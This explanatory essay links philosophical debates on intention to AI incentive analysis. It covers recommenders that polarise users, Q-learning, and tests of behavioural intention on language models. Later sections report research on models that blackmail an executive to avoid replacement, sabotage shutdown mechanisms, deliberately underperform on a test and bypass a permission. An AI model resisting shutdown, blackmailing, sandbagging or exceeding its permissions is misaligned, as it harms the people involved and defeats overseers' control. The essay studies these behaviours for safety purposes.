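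Kamm considers what the victims can claim. The children in the hospital die in either raid, and she denies that they have a right that the pilot hold back merely because his intention is wrong. Quinn holds that they do have a stronger claim against someone who kills them as a means. To support Quinn, McMahan describes a man whom an enemy is about to murder. You may let the murder happen, because you would suffer several broken bones in saving him, but you may not shoot him first to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would die at the same time anyway. If the children had no complaint against the terror bomber because they would die anyway, this man would have no complaint against being shot. This is a problem for Thomson and Kamm, who both want to keep the view that killing is often worse than letting die.

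Bennett accepts that the terror bomber intends the civilian deaths and the strategic bomber does not, but he questions how much this difference matters. Both pilots work hard to carry out a raid that they know will kill, and both would be glad to hear that many civilians had died. The terror bomber would be glad because of what will follow from the deaths, and the strategic bomber because they show that his bombs hit the target. Bennett cannot see why it should matter so much whether the useful event comes after the deaths or before them.

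Anyone who gives up the doctrine still has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. Scanlon answers that war allows an exception to the ban on killing innocent people only when the act brings a military advantage, such as the destruction of a weapons factory, and the harm is proportionate. On his view, terror is not such an advantage. McMahan objects that military advantage matters only because it helps to win a just war, which terror might also do. Scanlon's rule concerns how the raid leads to victory, so an analyst could apply it to a diagram without knowing what the pilot intends.

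The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Scanlon still gives intention a role in judging how an agent deliberated. That role may matter more when choosing an agent than when choosing an act. McMahan imagines a commander with two pilots for the raid on the facility. One would fly it for the right reason but would probably miss, while the other would certainly hit the target but only wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act wrongly but that the commander is permitted to send him, because the effects of this one raid are what count. The commander would have to reconsider before giving him a second mission, because if the children had been in a shelter during the first raid, this pilot would have a reason to go back for them.

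## A Q-learner drawn in two ways: whose optimization counts?

Unlike the example of the commander and two pilots, where it is clear who decides and what each of them wants, a program that learns by trial and error can make it hard to tell which part is the agent. Carey illustrates this with an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an instrumental control incentive (ICI) appears or disappears depending on which part the analyst treats as the agent.

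### One table, two diagrams

*Q-learning* keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates the total reward that follows from taking that action in that state. As *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) explains, the program learns these values directly from its prediction errors, without building a model of its environment. After each action it observes the reward *r* and the next state *s*′, and adjusts the entry:

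*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ sets how heavily later rewards are weighted. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another.

In the earlier recommender example, neutral posts earn 5 clicks and polarising posts earn 4, plus 3 more because they harden opinions. The program makes one decision per user, so there is no later reward to discount. If the entry for polarising posts starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, showing them to three users raises it to 3.5, 5.25 and then 6.125. With more users it approaches 7, while the entry for neutral posts approaches 5, so the program learns to show polarising posts. The table contains nothing about opinions, although 3 of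 the 7 clicks come from hardening them.

An analyst could draw this recommender in two ways:

- **As an agent that maximizes clicks.** Arrows run from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. If opinions stayed soft, clicks would fall from 7 to 4, so there is an ICI on opinions.
- **As a function that maximizes its own estimate.** The utility is now the table entry, which depends only on the state and the chosen posts. Posts still change opinions and clicks, but clicks are no longer a utility. If opinions stayed soft, the entry would still be 7, so there is no ICI on opinions.

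In the second diagram the recommender doesn't formally intend to harden opinions either, because intention has the same graphical criterion. It can still have an impact incentive, since the best policy moves opinions away from where neutral posts would leave them. Carey points out that the physical system is the same in both cases, and that its harmful influence may be just as closely tuned to the reward.

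This problem is more serious than the one with the AI assistant, where redrawing the diagram changed what the assistant intended but left the ICI in place. Here the two diagrams differ in what the agent maximizes. If both are acceptable, whether the recommender has an ICI depends partly on which one is chosen. A developer could also use that choice to clear any Q-learner of seeking to influence the outside world, because every Q-learner uses its own estimates to pick its actions.

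### Selected influence and chosen influence

It helps to ask why the entry is 7. So far, sought influence has meant influence that an agent is optimized to obtain, which can mean two things. Influence is *selected* if training kept a behaviour because of its effect, and *chosen* if the agent itself picks the behaviour because of its effect.

To test whether training selected the influence, we change the world before training starts. If posts had never hardened opinions, the entry for polarising posts would have settled at 4, and the recommender would have shown neutral posts. So training kept the polarising policy because it hardened opinions.

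To test whether the influence is chosen, we stop further learning after training and change the world so that posts no longer harden opinions. The entry stays at 7, and the recommender keeps showing polarising posts for 4 clicks when neutral posts would get 5. A program that planned with a model of its users would switch to neutral posts without retraining, once its model included the change.

So training selects for the Q-learner's influence on opinions, but the Q-learner does not choose that influence. The diagram with actual clicks shows what training rewards, while the diagram with the table entry shows how the finished program picks its posts. Formal intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, depends on the agent's own model of the world, so it is meant to capture chosen influence. An ICI can describe selected or chosen influence, depending on which diagram the analyst uses.

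### Learners that were supposed to ignore the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training can select for influence on the future even when each learner's objective gives the future no weight. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own data, as when a recommender drives away users it predicts poorly. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise the incentive is *hidden*.

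In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect. This earns −0.5 per round, while constant cooperation would earn 0. In a diagram of the learner's current decision, no path runs from the next round to its utility, so there is no ICI on the next round.

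Simple learners did defect. Krueger and his co-authors then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The news-site test of path-specific objectives used similar selection. In large populations, many learners then cooperated. Each still learned only from its current reward, but those that had cooperated before were earning more, so the procedure copied them. It thus selected for influence on later rounds without any learner choosing that influence. Results were similar in a second test, where learners could make a worse prediction now to make a later one easier.

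Selection can depend on several rounds, which partly explains why learners cooperated. But they also cooperated when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation goes together with high rewards.

To check this, they ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no selection between learners. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The table of rewards shows how this can happen. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. Now suppose that in nine out of ten rounds the program repeats its previous action:

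- cooperating earns 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1
- defecting earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4

Cooperation now looks better because the program credits its current action with a reward that its previous action earned. Defecting would look better if actions did not influence the next round, so that influence sustains cooperation, but only because the program credits the reward to the wrong action.

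Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation fell nearly to the simple learners' level, although it still reached 20 percent in some small populations.

The remedy did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news site, where each article made users more interested in similar articles. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and more. At equal accuracy, it caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60 percent. They built the changes in interests into the simulation, so the experiment tests how selection amplifies those changes, not whether they would occur in real users.

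A developer who analyses only the individual learner would miss this. A company that keeps whichever finished chatbot the most users return to is carrying out the same selection, but more slowly.

### Finding the agent by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental way to decide what to draw as an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in its actions' effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

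Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, or if the mouse usually slipped, going left would be better. A mouse that learned of either change would switch, so its choice is a decision.

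The experimenter removes causal links to find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It would still respond to the cheese if getting the cheese had no further effects, so getting the cheese is its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. They recommend it as a test for whether a system is trying to influence something or influences it only incidentally.

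Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves the same way, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent when they include its training, but generally not once its policy is frozen.

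By this test, the Q-learner and its training together form an agent that maximizes clicks. If we change how posts affect opinions and retrain the Q-learner, it may show different posts. This supports the diagram with an ICI on opinions.

The step that looks up the highest entry also passes the test in a small way, because changing the entries changes which posts it picks. Kenton and colleagues treat a related system as two agents, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts their rewards. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Christiano had objected in 2019 that if an analyst draws only the critic as an agent, there is no ICI on the state or the reward, although the whole system is clearly trying to influence both.

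Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram leaves out an agent. The correct diagram has two, but the definition of an ICI covers only one, so they call for a new definition that captures what the two agents do jointly. Until one exists, an analyst can restore the ICI by merging the actor and critic into one agent. In Carey's version of the example, adding the table as a second decision-maker with accuracy as its goal would not change which variables meet the graphical criterion.

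### A predictor that has already learned the influence

The adaptation test also reveals a weakness in the proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions. Everitt and colleagues concluded from their diagram that this reward removes the ICI on later opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that the conclusion depends on how the model learned to predict clicks.

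Suppose the model learned from the site's ordinary records. Users who started with soft opinions and saw polarising posts clicked 7 times, including 3 extra clicks after their opinions hardened. The model therefore predicts 7 clicks for polarising posts and 5 for neutral ones, and the recommender shows polarising posts as before. If posts had not hardened opinions, the model would have learned to predict 4 clicks for polarising posts, and the recommender would have shown neutral ones. The recommender's policy depends on how posts change opinions, even though no path in the diagram runs from later opinions to the reward.

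A true path-specific objective avoids this by calculating the 4 clicks that polarising posts would earn if opinions stayed soft. The two designs can have the same diagram, so the arrows do not show which one a developer has built. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only if the rule behind each non-decision variable stays the same when the other rules change. The click-prediction rule fails this condition because the developer fitted it to how users react.

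### What adaptation leaves open

Adaptation is a broad test. Like the test by Kasirzadeh and Evans, it flags even a recommender that leaves opinions alone because hardening them would lose clicks.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model omits the real utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. If it omits a decision, the procedure labels the decision's direct effects as decisions. The procedure can also merge separate agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot whose goal is whatever the person wants. Carey adds that it matters which variables the analyst treats as rules and which as ordinary events, and regards this as a question for further research.

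Still, some boundaries suit a given purpose better than others. A developer who wants to prevent harmful influence should draw the boundary around every process that might keep a behaviour because of its effect, even selection among finished systems. An ICI is then a property of the system together with the process that produced it. A court that wants to know what a program predicted has more reason to look at the finished program alone.

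### A lock with two dials

Most real systems make many decisions, and whether an agent has an incentive at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock that opens only if an agent sets both dials to 9. If the first dial is at 9, the agent has an ICI on the second dial, because any other number keeps the lock closed. If the first dial is at 8, the agent has no ICI on the second, because the lock stays closed whatever it does next.

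Carey therefore defines four strengths of incentive. The strength depends on which policies at the other decisions produce the incentive. The table illustrates them with different conditions for opening the lock, and gives the strongest version of the ICI on the second dial under each condition.

| What earns a reward | The ICI on the second dial holds under |
|---|---|
| Second dial at 9, first dial at any number | Every policy |
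| Both dials at 9 | Every optimal policy |
| Both dials at 9, or first dial at 0 | At least one optimal policy |
| Both dials at 9 for 1 point, or first dial at 0 for 2 points | At least one policy, but no optimal one |

Each strength implies all the weaker ones. The weakest matters for agents that are still learning. With the last lock, a fully trained agent sets the first dial to 0 and has no use for the second. But an agent that has so far learned only to set the first dial to 9 has an ICI on the second, and may act on that incentive before discovering the better prize.

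The graphical criterion for a single decision can rule out all four strengths. The analyst treats every other decision as a chance variable and checks for a path from the remaining decision through the variable in question to utility. If there is no such path, no policy at the other decisions can create an ICI.

More recent work has made such models easier to build and solve. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models so that an analyst can join small models together, restrict the available options and repeat a model over time, with a discount factor that may vary. Its stated contributions concern economic and social simulation and do not include new definitions of incentives.

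Benthall and Lujan's method can bring back Christiano's problem. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much to save. Benthall and Lujan solve the later period first and replace it with a function that gives the value of each amount of savings. The consumer's first decision then has a path to utility through savings, but later spending no longer appears as a variable. It is only implicit in an estimate of future value, just as users' opinions were only implicit in the Q-learner's table.

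### Training that looks one step ahead

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues tested against cheating over several steps, replaces later rewards in the training signal with an overseer's advance approval. This change is meant to prevent selected influence as well as chosen influence.

The recommender shows two posts in a row. A polarising first post gets 1 click and leads to an average of 4.5 more, while a neutral one gets 2 and leads to an average of 3 more. Ordinary training counts all the clicks, so the recommender starts with the polarising post, which averages 5.5 in total against 5. MONA without any approval counts only the first post's clicks, so the recommender starts with the neutral post. But if the overseer's approval equals the expected number of later clicks, the recommender starts with the polarising post again. The overseer has then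 looked ahead and endorsed the influence, so the optimization that counts is partly the overseer's.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest another way the incentive could return. If a developer trains twenty recommenders with MONA and keeps the one with the most clicks over whole sessions, this selection uses the later rewards that training left out. It would favour any recommender that happened to polarise its users at the start, even if the overseer never approved of polarising them.

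## A game-playing agent and language models: inferring intention from behaviour

An agent's intentions depend on its model of the world, but an observer usually can't inspect that model, and a Q-learner may not have one. Ward and colleagues therefore also define *behavioural intention*, which an observer can test by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its policy. The observer needs to know how the environment works, but not what the agent wants.

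### Fixing an outcome and watching the response

Write Γ for a rule that gives the policy an agent would follow in each version of its environment. *M* is the actual environment, in which the agent follows policy π. The observer then fixes some variables *Y*, in chosen settings *W*, at the values they take under π. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*<sub>*Y*<sub>π</sub>|*W*</sub>)

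and no smaller choice of variables or settings would make it change its policy.

If an observer arranged for the insurer to pay Bob, the arsonist, whether or not his garage burned, Bob would leave the garage alone. If the observer instead arranged for Alice's car to burn whatever Bob did, he would still light the fire. The observer could conclude that Bob intends the payment but not the loss of the car, without knowing how much he values either.

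Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it follows a policy with the highest expected utility in every altered version of the environment. Second, the agent must choose its policy over an alternative only if it is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values π would produce anyway doesn't change what π earns. If an optimal agent then switches to another policy, that policy must earn at least as much as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if another policy earns more once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal agent must abandon π. If the two earn the same, the second condition makes the agent switch.

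If Bob's garage were going to burn down by itself, he would do equally well whether or not he lit a fire. Under the subjective definition, he intends the garage to burn, but an observer would see him change his behaviour only if he broke the tie by staying at home.

Both conditions are strict. The first excludes a trained Q-learner that has stopped learning. If an observer hardened everyone's opinions in advance, neutral posts would earn more clicks than polarising ones, but the program would keep showing polarising posts because its Q-table would not change. Under the test, the program intends to harden opinions only if the observer lets it learn again, which again raises the question of what counts as the agent. The second condition excludes the recommender that addicts its users although matching their tastes would earn just as much.

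### A coin, an ambulance and a banana

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then placed the coin in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it. By this test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

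The first agent was trained to get the coin, so an analyst who looked only at the training objective would have misjudged its intention. Training selected a habit of running right because it led to coins, but the agent did not choose to run right for that reason. But the experiment fixed only one outcome, so it shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that in theory they should check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible in practice.

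They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

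In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana at the start, it agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In a further version, the instructions included the condition that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana".

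These are single examples without statistics. The banana conversation is more convincing because it includes a comparison with an apple, which shows that GPT-4 did not give up at the mention of just any fruit. The ambulance conversation has no such comparison.

### An answer that changes for another reason

Ward and colleagues also report a case where the test seems to fail. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already had this knowledge, it refused. GPT-4 changed its answer when the user was guaranteed to have the knowledge anyway, so the test implies that it had aimed to give the user that knowledge.

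One explanation is that GPT-4 did not recognise what the text was about until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Another is that it understood the text all along, but gave more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the subject explicitly. Ward and colleagues think that GPT-4 may have intended to impart the knowledge in the second case. On either explanation, besides fixing an outcome, the added sentence changed what GPT-4 recognised or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm.

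This problem is likely to arise whenever the environment is a conversation. A sentence in a prompt, unlike an intervention in a causal model, is also evidence, which a language model can use to reinterpret the whole situation. Bennett's strategic bomber does the same when he hears that nobody died and infers that his bombs missed the factory.

The behavioural test can mislead even when the intervention is perfectly clean, because it shares a flaw with additive intent. For example, a recommender might not show neutral posts, even though they are the only posts that get more clicks when opinions harden. It would switch to them if opinions hardened regardless of what it showed, so the test would wrongly classify the hardening as intended.

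*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses sets of multiple-choice questions instead of single conversations. For example, a model might suggest a painkiller to a user with a headache, then have to choose again after learning that the user has already taken one. The model scores a point if both answers are helpful and the second differs from the first. GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score, and the smallest models did worst.

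However, a weak model may score badly, whatever its aim, because it fails to notice that the user has taken a painkiller. Low scores were also misleading on questions about unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the user that person's job. One Llama chat model scored lowest for intending such means, but it typically chose the unethical action even when the goal no longer required it. Because its choice didn't change, the test counted the action as unintended.

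Models can also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers warn that some edits change several things at once, and that trivial rewording can alter details such as the name of a story's protagonist.

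Repeating each prompt many times, as they did, at least separates the effect of an edit from chance. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the randomness by keeping a response fixed and measuring how an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

### Do models blackmail for the reasons they give?

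Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which tempts people to infer the models' intentions from the text. In a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Some models blackmail him. Anthropic found that either a threat to the model or a conflict between its goals and the company's was enough to trigger this behaviour.

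LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes reasoning in which GPT-4.5 described an imminent threat to its existence and then drafted an extortion email. The institute argues that a court would treat the same words from a human as proof of intent.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences influence the decision. For each of four other reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue from that point, 100 times per sentence. Models often restate a removed idea later, so the researchers kept removing it until it no longer reappeared, and compared the resulting decisions with those made when the sentence was present.

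Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of decisions only slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no difference. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more effect.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that self-preservation plays no part. Removing the sentence also leaves the threat of replacement in the emails. Similarly, Bob would burn his garage whether or not he talked to himself about the insurance. To test whether a model blackmails to survive, an experimenter would have to guarantee its survival, for instance with an email that cancels the replacement. A conflict of goals can also trigger blackmail, so the experimenter might have to resolve that too before the behaviour changed.

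Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, changed the situation instead of the model's reasoning. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. The table shows how often it added one when they removed some of the possible reasons for doing so.

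| Change to the scenario | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Remove the ethically troubling content | 35% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Remove several reasons at once | about 3% |

When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every case and ethics in only 84 percent, although the ethical content had the larger effect. The model warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs but a regulator in only 23 percent, which suggests that it was trying to protect people about to make a financial decision.

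Some reasons had a clear effect only after others were removed. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but it cut the rate from 19 to 3 percent in a version without several of the other reasons. Testing one reason at a time would not have revealed this, which is why the formal definitions allow for sets of reasons.

Aditya and Gerson also checked what their main edit, removing the ethical content, had changed. The share of justifications that mentioned ethics fell from 84 to 26 percent. A similar check might have revealed what went wrong in GPT-4's translation. Still, most of Aditya and Gerson's edits remove reasons to give a warning without guaranteeing the warning's result. A closer test of intention would tell the model that the investors had already read the file about the surveillance.

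### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

The difference between removing a behaviour and finding its aim is also central to a dispute about shutdown. Palisade Research had reported that some models block a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once told that allowing shutdown took priority. The team concluded from this and from the model's reasoning that the model had been trying to finish its task.

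A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers another explanation. The model may recognise that staying switched on is useful for many goals, but give this less weight than an explicit instruction.

We can compare the two explanations with made-up numbers. Suppose one model gains 5 by finishing its task and another gains 5 by staying on. Blocking shutdown subtracts 2 from either model's gain if the instruction to allow shutdown is vague, and 10 if it is explicit. The table shows the net gain from blocking.

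| Situation | Model that wants to finish | Model that wants to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 3, blocks | 3, blocks |
| Explicit instruction | −5, allows | −5, allows |
| Vague instruction, but another program will finish the task | −2, allows | 3, blocks |

We can tell which model we have by guaranteeing that somebody else will finish the task, which is the intervention to use under the definition of behavioural intention. Clarifying the instruction would not help, because it stops both models.

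*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, and their behaviour depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions. The large number of trials makes these rates reliable, but we can infer an aim from them only if the trials vary what resisting would achieve.

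A reply to *Why did my model do that?* makes a similar point about OpenAI's o3, which had deliberately done badly on a test. Aditya and Gerson attribute this almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. The reply disputes this, citing earlier experiments that also varied the consequences for the model.

### Goals, world models and unused information

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether a key was useful to a language model moving through a small grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, it did so in only 17 percent of runs, so it had picked up the key mostly as a means of reaching the goal.

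The model was still somewhat drawn to the key when the key was useless, since 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. A researcher studying influence could similarly stop opinions from affecting clicks and see whether a recommender that adapts still hardens those opinions.

Other researchers measure goal-directedness as a whole. One measure that Arghal and colleagues describe accounts for a model's abilities, so that lack of skill is not mistaken for lack of effort. Another is based on how well a utility function predicts what the agent does. They also report the objection, from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), that behavioural measures work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and several interacting agents. A more basic limitation is that we could not tell from a high score whether an agent sought its influence, because a recommender could be fully directed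 at clicks whether it hardened opinions to get them or as a by-product.

Research on world models is more relevant to what an agent can foresee. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments with randomness.

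An extracted model might show that a recommender predicts the posts it shows will harden opinions, which is the kind of evidence a court would need for oblique intention. It would not show that the recommender chose the posts in order to harden opinions. The extraction method also takes the agent's goal as given, so it can't reveal what the goal is.

An agent can have relevant information and still fail to act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by a language model in a similar grid. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. They calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases, the model correctly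 reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

These figures are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 45 percent of the model's actions after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. The timing results are firmer. The model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the text also stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled first, typically more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Reasons that appear late in the text may therefore come after the decision they seem to explain.

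Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for doing this and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better than an investigator that had only read the conversation. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never detected that the feature caused the behaviour.

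Anthropic uses such tools to support claims like the claim that a model saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it not seen doing so as legitimate. They recommend checking such claims by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity, but acknowledge that changes that isolate the suspected cause are often hard to design.
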